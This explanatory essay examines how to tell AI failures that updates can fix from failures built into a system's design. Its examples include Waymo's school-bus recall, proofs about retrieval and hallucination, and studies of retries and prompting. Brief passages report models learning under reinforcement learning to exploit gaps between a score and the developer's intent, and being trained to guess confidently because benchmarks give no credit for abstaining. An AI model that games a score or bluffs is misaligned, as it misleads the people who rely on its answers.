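# Telling AI failures that can be patched from failures built into a system's design

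## What it means for a failure to be patchable or built in

Developers of AI systems usually respond to a reported failure by updating the system. A failure is patchable if such an update removes it, including in situations the developer did not prepare for. It is built in if it comes from the system's design or initial training data, and so persists after any update that changes neither. Evaluators and regulators often have to judge which kind a failure is long before anyone knows its cause.

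Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Alphabet, reported such a case to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, in the autumn of 2025. Its driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive on before the lights went off. Waymo explained the fault in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and after that the software sometimes classed a stopped taxi as being in the bus's way and moved it. Waymo's engineers wrote a correction that ranks staying put above getting out of the way. The company decided on 30 October to release the correction and had installed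 it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

Austin ISD, the city's school district, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout took another twelve days. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo, "Was an appropriate software fix implemented or developed to mitigate this concern?" By January the count was 24. The latest incidents listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* were on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all well after the rollout.

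At least one of these had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the January incident. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Correcting the car's priorities would not prevent a person from making that mistake.

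On 6 November 2026, a year after the rollout, NHTSA opened a formal review of the remedy, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Most of the incidents came after Waymo had declared the fix complete, Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and the agency wants to establish what caused them. Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). Both statements can be true, but they don't establish whether later updates removed the failure or made it rarer, or whether there was ever a single failure to remove.

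### Where failures enter

A driving system combines many separately built parts. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are built in a more uniform sequence of stages, and a repair made at a late stage may or may not fix a problem introduced at an early one.

The developer first chooses an architecture, the fixed arrangement of computations through which every input passes. The architecture determines, among other things, how much text the model can take in at once and how much computation goes into each word of output. The model will fail at a task that needs more than the architecture allows, however well the rest of development goes. The architecture also contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, which start out random and are set by training.

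Pretraining is the first and longest training phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Training tries to improve a score called the objective, which for a language model is usually how well it predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in existing text. The data can cause failures by lacking something altogether, showing it only in a skewed form, or repeating an error so often that the model reproduces it. The objective also causes failures, because next-word prediction rewards likely text, which includes popular falsehoods.

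Pretraining produces the base model. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. If the examples are few or very similar, the model may learn their wording but not the rule behind them. Some safety training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. Many developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts and training adjusts it toward those that score well. The model can then learn to exploit any gap between the score and what the developer wanted.

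A finished model is part of a product that also includes standing instructions, filters, search tools, stored memory and human staff, such as Waymo's remote assistant. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats the whole product as what works or fails. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong, although no component appears to have failed in isolation.

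### The ladder of repairs

A repair is any change meant to remove a failure. Repairs differ enormously in price, and for a model of the kind just described they run roughly in this order:

1. A new prompt or filter. The developer rewrites the instructions that accompany each request, or screens what goes in and out. The parameters stay as they are.
2. Fine-tuning or RL. New examples or new scores adjust the parameters of the existing model.
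3. Continued pretraining. The developer goes back to the base model, trains it further on added text with the pretraining objective, and then repeats the fine-tuning and RL.
4. Retraining on other data. The architecture stays, and pretraining starts again from random parameters on a changed body of data.
5. A new architecture or objective.
6. Redesign or withdrawal of the product.

Prompts, filters, fine-tuning and RL are patches because they come after pretraining and leave the architecture and original training data unchanged. Retraining on different data and more extensive changes are not patches. Continued pretraining is a borderline case. Like a patch, it leaves the original data in place, but it trains the base model further with its original objective, and the developer must then redo everything done to the model after pretraining. Reports should say explicitly when continued pretraining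 fixed a failure, because both "we patched it" and "we had to go back to pretraining" would be misleading.

Developers sometimes restrict a system's use before they can repair it. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while the final remedy was still under development. For cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, the interim measure in NHTSA's acknowledgement was to restrict freeway driving while engineers worked on software to detect the zones. Both measures were partial withdrawals that gave Waymo time to develop a repair. Closed freeway lanes were still a reason for recall at the end of November 2026, when Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over that problem and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals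 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Patchable by what, at what cost, to what standard

Whether a failure is patchable or built in depends on conditions such as how many examples and how much computing time are available to fix it. With unlimited amounts of both, fine-tuning becomes close to retraining the model and could remove almost any failure that the architecture does not force. A developer who promises that fine-tuning will solve a problem has therefore said little unless they also say how much fine-tuning they mean.

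The standard of success matters at least as much, and in Austin the parties used different ones. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. That may well be true, since the district had been counting 1.5 violations a week in the autumn and counted five more between its letter and mid-January, a period that included the Christmas holiday. But converting these counts into failure rates would require the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period, and Pan and colleagues observe that incident records rarely include such exposure data. The assistant chief of the district's police looked at repeat offences instead. About 98 percent of drivers who received one such ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, so the fleet, counted as a single driver, was among the few that reoffended. If Wilson is right, NHTSA's standard is stricter still,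 because it requires the remedy to demonstrably eliminate the risk.

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it defines failure, states the system's intended operating conditions, and includes evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested. A patch changes the configuration, so the developer has to retest both the original failure and anything else the patch could have affected. For example, Waymo's feature for clearing the path of buses had done no known harm around stopped school buses until a change to a different part of the software triggered it.

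A failure is patchable if a patch of a given kind and cost removes it to a given standard, including on cases the patch was not trained on. A filter that blocks the ten questions in a complaint but lets a rewording through has not patched the failure. A failure is built in if removing it requires changing the architecture, the training objective, the original data or the product design. This is a technical finding and differs from a court's idea of a design defect. In practice, it is useful to ask what level of change a failure needs.

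### Three claims that sound alike

People who call a failure "fundamental" may mean that the design cannot do the task with any setting of its parameters. They may instead mean that a good setting exists but training did not find it. Or they may mean that the training examples fit the right behavior and a wrong one equally well, and the model learned the wrong one.

A toy problem that can be checked by hand shows the difference between a patchable failure and a built-in one. In the "exclusive or" task, a model gets two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and must answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model can only compute a weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and answer 1 when the sum is above zero. To get (1,0) and (0,1) right, it needs $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$. To get (0,0) right it needs $b \le 0$, and to get (1,1) right it needs $w_1 + w_2 + b \le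 0$. Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, hence $w_1 + w_2 + b > -b \ge 0$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so the failure is built into this design and no training data can fix it.

Adding an intermediate layer of two units makes a solution possible. Each unit computes its own weighted sum $z$ and passes on $r(z)$, the larger of $z$ and 0. The formula $r(x_1 + x_2) - 2r(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ then gives the right answer on all four inputs. Training can still fail to find a solution. If the random starting values put both units' sums below zero on every input, small changes to their weights don't affect the output. The training procedure then cannot determine which way to adjust those weights, and the model keeps giving the same answer to every input. Retraining from new random starting values would probably fix this.

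In the final case, training works perfectly but the data omits (1,1). The three remaining examples fit "exclusive or" and plain "or" equally well, so they don't determine which one the developer intended. Adding the missing example would resolve the ambiguity.

A tester who sees only a wrong answer on (1,1) cannot tell which of these has happened, although one calls for a new architecture and another for a single extra example. Missing data does not by itself make a failure built in, because fine-tuning can sometimes supply what was absent. Whether it can in a given case has to be tested. The tester also cannot simply look inside a large model to find the cause. In May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the work of 75 experts chaired by Bengio (2024), described the techniques for explaining why a model produces a given output as "severely limited". Those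 techniques have since advanced, but most judgments about whether a failure can be patched still rest on indirect evidence.

### Tasks that no system can do

One design cannot compute exclusive or, but a slightly larger one can. Some tasks may be impossible for every design. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to identify such tasks in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They wanted to counter the assumption, common among critics and policymakers, that deployed AI works. They started with a public repository of over 800 AI incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. They kept cases in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. This left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each with the element or cause that had failed, merged and regrouped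 the tags over several rounds, and then picked well-documented cases to illustrate the result.

Their taxonomy has four classes. Engineering failures come from poor design, poor implementation or missing safety features. Post-deployment failures occur when a system meets changed conditions, deliberate attacks or unplanned uses. Communication failures are false or misleading claims about what a product can do. The fourth class, impossible tasks, covers systems that cannot be fixed because machine learning cannot do what they were built to do.

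Raji and colleagues call some of these tasks conceptually impossible because no plausible connection exists between the data and the thing to be predicted. Their example is inferring criminality from a person's face, which researchers at Harrisburg University said in 2020 they could do "with no racial bias". Other tasks are practically impossible because the necessary data are out of reach. Predictive policing would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and Raji and colleagues argue that such records do not and never will exist, since victims report unevenly and police find crime where they look for it. They acknowledge that a task can be practically impossible for some developers but not others. For example, several medical tasks are out of reach in the United States mainly because its health records are fragmented and driven by billing.

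If a task is conceptually impossible, only the top rung of the ladder remains. This is a strong verdict, and the paper acknowledges that the arguments for it sometimes rest on philosophical or morally contested grounds and can be hard to use in practice. The sample also consists of cases that reached the press, so it shows the variety of failures but is a poor guide to how often they occur.

The other classes describe where a failure came from, which does not determine what would fix it. Idaho's formula for setting disability assistance counts as an implementation failure, but no patch to the formula would have made up for the two-thirds of records its makers had thrown out as erroneous before deriving it. By contrast, better product design could have fixed a Nest smoke detector that people could silence with a wave of the hand. Recognizing a wave with complete accuracy is impossible, but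 the danger came from the lack of a failsafe against switching the alarm off by accident.

### The two errors and their costs

When a regulator accepts a patch that doesn't work, people remain exposed to a danger that everyone now believes is gone. In Austin, one of the five violations after Waymo's assurance involved a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo's December 2025 filing records no collisions from the behavior, but failures in other systems have done harm. Raji and colleagues cite Michigan's fraud-detection system, which falsely flagged over 20,000 claims for unemployment benefits; one claimant went bankrupt and waited two years for the state to clear him. Buyers also lose money. The cancer center MD Anderson spent $62 million and years of effort on IBM's Watson, then cancelled its contracts with no results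 to show.

The opposite error is to condemn a design that its developer could have fixed. Banerjee and Chanda (2020), in *AI Failures*, came close to this when they asserted that no added data, better design or better hardware would cure failures of moral judgment in AI. Their main example was a robot called Sophia, which was asked on stage in 2016 whether it wanted to destroy humans. Told "Please say 'no'", it replied that it would destroy humans. Ordinary chatbots now interpret that sentence correctly. The wider claim about moral judgment may be right, but one machine's misreading of a sentence is not evidence about what all designs can do.

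Condemning a system also means losing whatever good it does. By Waymo's own figures through June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. Waymo chose the comparison, and it doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses. But if it is even roughly right, grounding the whole fleet because of that behavior would probably have led to more serious injuries overall.

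How sure a regulator needs to be that a patch will hold depends on how much harm would come from wrongly accepting the patch and from wrongly condemning the design. Let $p$ be the probability that the patch will not hold, $A$ the harm from wrongly accepting it and $C$ the harm from wrongly condemning the design. Refusing the patch is the better choice when $pA > (1-p)C$, or equivalently when $p > C/(A+C)$. If wrongly accepting the patch would do nine times as much harm as wrongly condemning the design, the break-even point is a 10 percent chance that the patch will fail.

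Both downsides also depend on what else the regulator or the developer does in the meantime. Austin ISD had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when students board and leave their buses, but Wilson reports that Waymo declined. Waymo would have lost part of its service on school days, but the pause would have protected students whether the fault lay in the software, the remote staff or somewhere nobody had yet looked.

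## Mathematical proofs that a design cannot do a task

The exclusive-or argument was a small proof of impossibility, and proofs about larger systems have the same form. They show that, for every setting of its parameters, a system with a given design fails on at least one input of a given task. If such a proof applies to a product, there is no need to test whether fine-tuning or more data would help, because both change only the parameters.

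It is hard to tell whether a proof applies to a real system, because a mathematician has to define the task exactly, often more strictly than any user would, and replace the system with an idealized one. The input that causes the failure may also be one that nobody ever enters. The best-known recent proofs concern search engines and chatbots, and both support narrower conclusions than they first seem to.

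### One vector per document

Many search systems, including some that fetch documents for chatbots, represent each document as an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers that a language model computes from the text in advance. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a list of $d$ numbers too. The system scores each document by multiplying its list with the query's entry by entry and adding up the products, then returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores. This is fast even with millions of documents, since the model only has to process the query.

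Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions $d$ such a system needs if users may want any set of $k$ documents out of $n$. They assume vectors of length 1, as nearly all current systems use, so scores lie between −1 and 1. A set $S$ is retrievable with margin $\gamma$ if some query vector $u_S$ gives every document in $S$ a score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every document outside it. Without a margin, a slight rounding of the stored numbers could change the results. If every set of $k$ documents is retrievable with margin $\gamma$, then

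$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d,$$

where the left side is the number of such sets.

The proof is a sphere-packing argument. For any two different sets $S$ and $T$, some document $i$ is only in $S$ and some document $j$ is only in $T$. The query $u_S$ scores $i$ at least $2\gamma$ above $j$, and $u_T$ scores $j$ at least $2\gamma$ above $i$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$, where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the document vectors. These vectors have length 1, so they are at most 2 apart, and $u_S$ and $u_T$ must therefore be at least $2\gamma$ apart. This means that balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most $((1+\gamma)/\gamma)^d$ small ones.

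With 100 documents and $k=2$, there are 4,950 pairs. A margin of 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of models in use, makes the right side $11^d$. Since $11^3$ is 1,331 and $11^4$ is 14,641, the system needs at least 4 dimensions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, well above that minimum. But for sets of 100 documents out of a million, the formula gives a minimum of 425 dimensions, and for sets of 1,000 it gives 3,296, not far below the 4,096 of the largest embeddings used in research.

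The margin accounts for much of the size of these larger figures. In *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues calculated the largest score gap that any arrangement of vectors can guarantee for all sets of $k$ documents, in any number of dimensions. For large collections, this gap is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. A margin of 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2, which is unattainable once $k$ passes about 25. So for sets of 100, no number of dimensions could meet the requirement behind the figure of 425. Without a margin, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to $k$ and does not depend on the size of the collection.

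Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that a system can get close to the best attainable margin with a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. They conclude that embedding-based search doesn't need a high dimension to work as well as it can. All three papers consider the same design but differ in how cleanly it has to separate right documents from wrong ones. An evaluator who cites the bound has to justify the level of separation they require.

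### Vectors trained on the answers

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit without a language model. They treated the document and query vectors as free parameters and trained them on the correct answers for every pair of documents. A real model has to compute its vectors from text, so it should do no better. They added documents until training could no longer get every pair right. For 100 documents, the vectors needed more than 18 dimensions, while the theorem gives a minimum of 4. They inferred that the theorem greatly understates what real systems need.

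Bangachev and colleagues reran the experiment with a different training objective, and most of the difference disappeared. The original objective, InfoNCE, makes all documents compete for each query, including the two correct ones, so it can penalize an arrangement that retrieves every pair correctly. The replacement, the sigmoid loss, scores each document for a query independently of the others. With it, the vectors needed close to 5 dimensions, the theoretical minimum in their setting, almost regardless of the number of documents. The earlier figure of 18 was mostly due to the objective, so an evaluator who blamed the architecture would have recommended the wrong repair.

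Five dimensions may still be too few in practice. For 100 documents, the general construction that Bangachev and colleagues analyze guarantees a margin of only about four ten-billionths, which rounding would erase. Trained vectors can achieve larger margins, but a system that must handle rounding and rewording will benefit from more dimensions.

### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each document lists what an invented person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as apples. Each query has exactly two correct answers. The 1,000 queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 people, and another 49,954 people are distractors.

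The best model with one vector per document found only 18.9 percent of the correct documents in its first 100 results. With the distractors removed, the best model still found only 54.3 percent in its first two results. Weller and colleagues then fine-tuned an embedding model on similar examples that used different likes. Its recall@10, the share of correct documents that appear among the first ten results, rose from near zero to at most 2.8 percent. Training on the test queries themselves raised it above 98 percent, so the model could memorize the answers but had not learned to find new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that reads the queries and documents together, answered all 1,000 queries on the 46 documents correctly.

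The theorem does not fully explain why fine-tuning failed and another architecture succeeded. The free vectors had fitted all pairs of 46 documents into 12 dimensions, and some of the models that failed had 4,096, far more than the task requires. Weller and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the result suggests "other architectural weaknesses".

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that the models were failing because they turned queries into the wrong vectors. The researchers kept each model's document vectors fixed and searched for a vector for each query that would retrieve the right documents, using 20 datasets from LIMIT and two collections of more realistic search tasks. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors found at least 95 percent of the correct documents, so the document vectors were good enough.

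Fine-tuning did not fix that. On LIMIT, Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the correct documents for new ones, even though every relevant document had appeared in training. GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps many vectors per document and can match individual words, reached 99.8 percent on new queries after fine-tuning. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) describes tasks where using many vectors has a provable advantage because a single vector would have to be exponentially large.

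So the failure on LIMIT is one of the cases where a good setting may exist but training does not find it. A buyer still has reason to prefer a different architecture over a promise of more fine-tuning, but that reason comes from experiments with particular training methods. Wikum and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning for 3,000 steps and acknowledge that better methods may exist.

They also proved that learning itself can be the obstacle. In a search task they constructed, a small network could answer every query perfectly, yet any learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many measurements to do noticeably better than chance. Under certain conditions, ordinary neural network training works this way. Such a proof applies only to the kind of learning it specifies. In this task, a program that looks at the examples one by one can recover the hidden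 rule quickly by solving linear equations.

### Two proofs about hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false, such as an invented birthday. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no language model can be free of them, so models used as general problem solvers will inevitably hallucinate. The paper assumes that both the model and the truth are computable functions, meaning that a computer program could produce their answers, and it counts every disagreement between the two as a hallucination. To prove such a claim, one can take any model and define a "truth" that differs from the model's answer to every question. This truth is computable because the model is, so no model can match every computable truth.

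The theorem assumes almost nothing about the model, so it is nearly useless for telling patchable failures from built-in ones. It covers every architecture and training method, including any redesign a regulator might demand. Replying "I don't know" also counts as a disagreement unless it is the designated answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need outside aids such as search tools. But a model with a search tool and a stored database is still a computer program, so the theorem applies to the combination too.

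*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply, accepts the theorem but disputes its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and almost never be wrong on those people ask.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a more informative proof about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, a model should hallucinate at least as often as the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. That share matters because of an estimate due to Alan Turing. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, then roughly 20 percent of further draws would be birthdays missing from the sample, and the model can only guess those.

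The original version had no prompts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in this framework is whatever the source of the training documents contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, added prompts and the option of answering "I don't know". Their main idea is that a model that generates only valid statements could also be used to recognize them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, and suppose the training data contains no errors. Use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model's probability of generating it is above $1/|E|$. Test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements from the data and half random errors.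 Then

$$\text{generation errors} \ge 2\cdot(\text{judging errors}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the data.

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Each error has weight $1/(2|E|)$ in the test, and if the judge accepts it, the model generates it with more than twice that probability. The argument for rejected valid statements uses the fact that a calibrated model gives rejected statements, as a group, about as much probability as they have in the data. Each valid statement in that group has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of the group's probability must go to errors.

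For patternless facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that can be filled in with numbers. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears just once with an answer, and let every question have at least $m$ wrong answers. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{generation errors} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers. If $s$ is 20 percent and there are 100 million examples, the two middle terms are about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. The model's error rate on birthday questions is then at least 18 percent minus $\delta$.

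### Abstaining, searching and changing the score

The argument now depends on $\delta$, which pretraining keeps small because a model with a large $\delta$ could improve its objective simply by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. The pretraining objective therefore does cause these hallucinations, but the finished product doesn't have to stay calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and its $\delta$ is large. Reinforcement learning can also make a model less calibrated, and OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before that stage and less so afterwards.

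The theorem's proof assumes calibration, which a patch can change, so a developer who cites the theorem to explain why hallucinations can't be fixed has misread it. Hallucinations come from the original training objective, but a later repair may still remove them, though the model would then leave more questions unanswered.

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on the way people test models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gives partial credit. Under such scoring a guess can only help, so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess. They propose telling the model a confidence target $t$, giving one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

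$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p>t$. With a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points. Training toward such a score would count as a patch.

Search tools help in another way, by supplying the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer hallucinations with search. But when a search finds nothing, the old scoring still rewards a guess.

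These replies affect how an evaluator should measure a repair. A model can cut its hallucination rate to zero by refusing every question, so the rate means little without the share of questions answered. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and errors at several confidence targets. Asking a model to hold back when it doesn't know may not be enough. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

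### What a model can compute in one pass

Some proofs concern the amount of computation a design allows. Kalai and colleagues give the old example of the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The two words before "her" or "his" are "out of" in both sentences, so the model cannot tell them apart. It will be wrong at least half the time, whatever its training data. A longer memory solves the problem but requires a new architecture.

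Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have access to the whole sentence, but they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. This also fixes the number of successive steps behind each word of output. Suppose the task is to work out where five cups on a table end up after a long list of swaps. The obvious method takes one step per swap. Theorists have shown that no fixed number of layers is enough once the list is long enough, at least for idealized transformers with limited numerical precision and given a standard assumption about the power of shallow circuits.

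The proof covers a single pass. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each written word becomes part of the input for another pass, so the number of successive steps grows with the amount it writes. Long multiplication also becomes easier when a model can write down its partial results. Letting a model write intermediate steps, or using RL to teach it to use them well, can therefore remove a failure without changing the architecture, even if that failure would be built in when the model had to answer at once.

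Counting letters is a small practical example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training V3's base model, spelled out the word letter by letter and got 1. In principle, eight letters are few enough to count in a single pass. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", and spelling it out separates the letters.

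### How often real use meets the limit

A regulator with a proof that some input must fail still doesn't know how many users will enter it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which combinations of documents a search system will miss, and they have no bound for systems that may make a few mistakes. Their theorem also requires every possible set of $k$ documents to be retrievable, which is far more than the search dataset QUEST tests. QUEST has 325,000 documents and queries with 20 correct answers each, which allows about $7\times10^{91}$ different sets of answers, but its queries cover at most 3,357 of them.

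Weller and colleagues are concerned that such small samples may hide the limit. Users can join unrelated topics with "or", and AI agents now send queries with five or more conditions, which could well bring real demand closer to the limit. For now LIMIT is an outlier. It scores 28.5 on a measure of how much the answers to different queries overlap, while the four other datasets that Weller and colleagues checked all score below 0.6. The high ceilings that Wikum and colleagues found on more realistic tasks also suggest that dimension rarely limits today's search systems.

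How much the hallucination theorem matters in practice depends on which facts users ask about. Einstein's birthday appears in the training data many times, and large models rarely get it wrong, while a private citizen's may appear only once, in an obituary. The same model, with the same architecture, objective and training, could therefore be reliable in a physics classroom and unreliable in an office that looks up ordinary people. To assess a particular product, an evaluator would have to sample its users' questions and estimate how many concern facts that appear so rarely in the training data.

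## Trials that attempt the repair

Most products have no proof that settles whether a failure can be patched. For these, the most direct test is to attempt the repair and check whether the failure goes away. It makes sense to start with the repair that takes the least effort, because if it works, the others are unnecessary.

### Asking the model again

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can get a question wrong once and right the next time. Asking again separates these chance errors from failures that need a repair, but it isn't a repair itself, since it changes nothing in the system.

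Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, sorted failures this way. They gave problems in school mathematics, graduate-level science and code prediction to models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and let each model try each problem ten times. They then tried to repair 1,423 cases in which a model had failed at least once. Retrying was enough in 43 percent. In 37 percent, another intervention at run time was clearly better, meaning that retries failed at least half the time and the intervention succeeded at least five percentage points more often. Nothing they tried worked in the remaining 20 percent.

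The other interventions also leave the model's parameters unchanged. One makes the choice of words more random at a point where the answer seems to have gone wrong. The rest add 70% of the model's score for each possible next word to 30% of the score from its ancestor, the version from before fine-tuning or RL. Unlike retrying, this mixing can change how the words are ranked. Suppose the model scores a wrong word 1 point above the right one, and the ancestor scores the right word 3 points above the wrong one. The wrong word's lead becomes $0.7\times1-0.3\times3=-0.2$, so the right word now scores higher. Such reversals can't explain all the rescued cases, since the conditions for them held in only a minority.

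To predict which intervention would help, the researchers computed three features from the word probabilities in failed attempts, without reading the text:

- Deformation spread is the share of words at which the model departs from its ancestor more than expected.
- Junction concentration is the largest such departure divided by the average one, so it is high when the trouble sits in one place.
- Junction steerability measures how far a little extra randomness would shift the choice of word at the point of largest departure.

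The rule from Islah and colleagues mixes in the ancestor everywhere if spread is the dominant feature, mixes it in at one point if concentration is, and adds randomness if steerability is. In the 37 percent of cases where at least one intervention clearly beat a retry, the rule raised the success rate from 16.3 to 28.5 percent. It did worse than a retry in the other cases, and the two tied over all 1,423. Islah and colleagues grouped the cases by outcome, so an evaluator doesn't know which group a new failure belongs to. The 37 percent figure is also probably somewhat too high, because it compares retries with the best of four interventions, and luck tends to inflate the highest of four measured rates.

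Islah and colleagues call failures that persist after retries "structural", meaning only that run-time changes did not help in models of up to about 4 billion parameters. The label is not a claim about architecture. Fine-tuning might well fix some of the 20 percent that no run-time change fixed, and a larger model might not have failed in those cases at all.

Repeated attempts can also give false reassurance. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 combinations of model and test set, including models as large as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It distinguishes committed failure, where a model settles on a wrong approach early in its answer, from persistent uncertainty, where it never settles. In committed failure, the model's uncertainty early in the answer should predict errors better than its uncertainty over the whole answer. In persistent uncertainty, the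 reverse should hold. The predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations. A model that commits early can give the same wrong answer every time, so ten matching answers are not evidence that the answer is right.

A retry may even replace a right answer with a wrong one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when retrying pays. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong answers among those selected for a retry. Suppose retrying repairs a fraction $R$ of the wrong answers and damages a fraction $D$ of the right ones. Accuracy then rises only if $\pi R > (1-\pi)D$, or equivalently

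$$\pi > \frac{D}{R+D}.$$

In Hegde's experiment with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, retries fixed 12.3 percent of wrong answers. At that rate, the same number of retries would have fixed only about 66 of 1,319 answers, even if a perfect detector had ensured that only wrong answers were retried. The formula applies to any repair that is also applied to cases the system already gets right.

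### Better instructions

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest change to the system itself. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, ICML 2026) tested how many errors this can correct. Nine models judged whether online comments were toxic, hateful or offensive, as defined by the makers of five datasets. At first the prompt only named the category. The researchers then added the dataset's own definition, four labeled examples, or both, and also had a program search for the most useful examples. The added instructions and examples corrected only 34.8 percent of the initial errors.

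Confident errors were the hardest to correct. Prompting corrected 20.8 percent of errors when the model had rated its own confidence above 90 percent, compared with 51.8 percent when it had rated it between 60 and 70 percent. Repeated prompting didn't help much. A sequence of three prompts, which added examples, then the definition, and then a request to reconsider, corrected 18.7 percent of errors in total. Larger models weren't reliably easier to correct. The correction rate was 44.2 percent for Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, and 27.8 percent for Qwen-2.5, with 72 billion.

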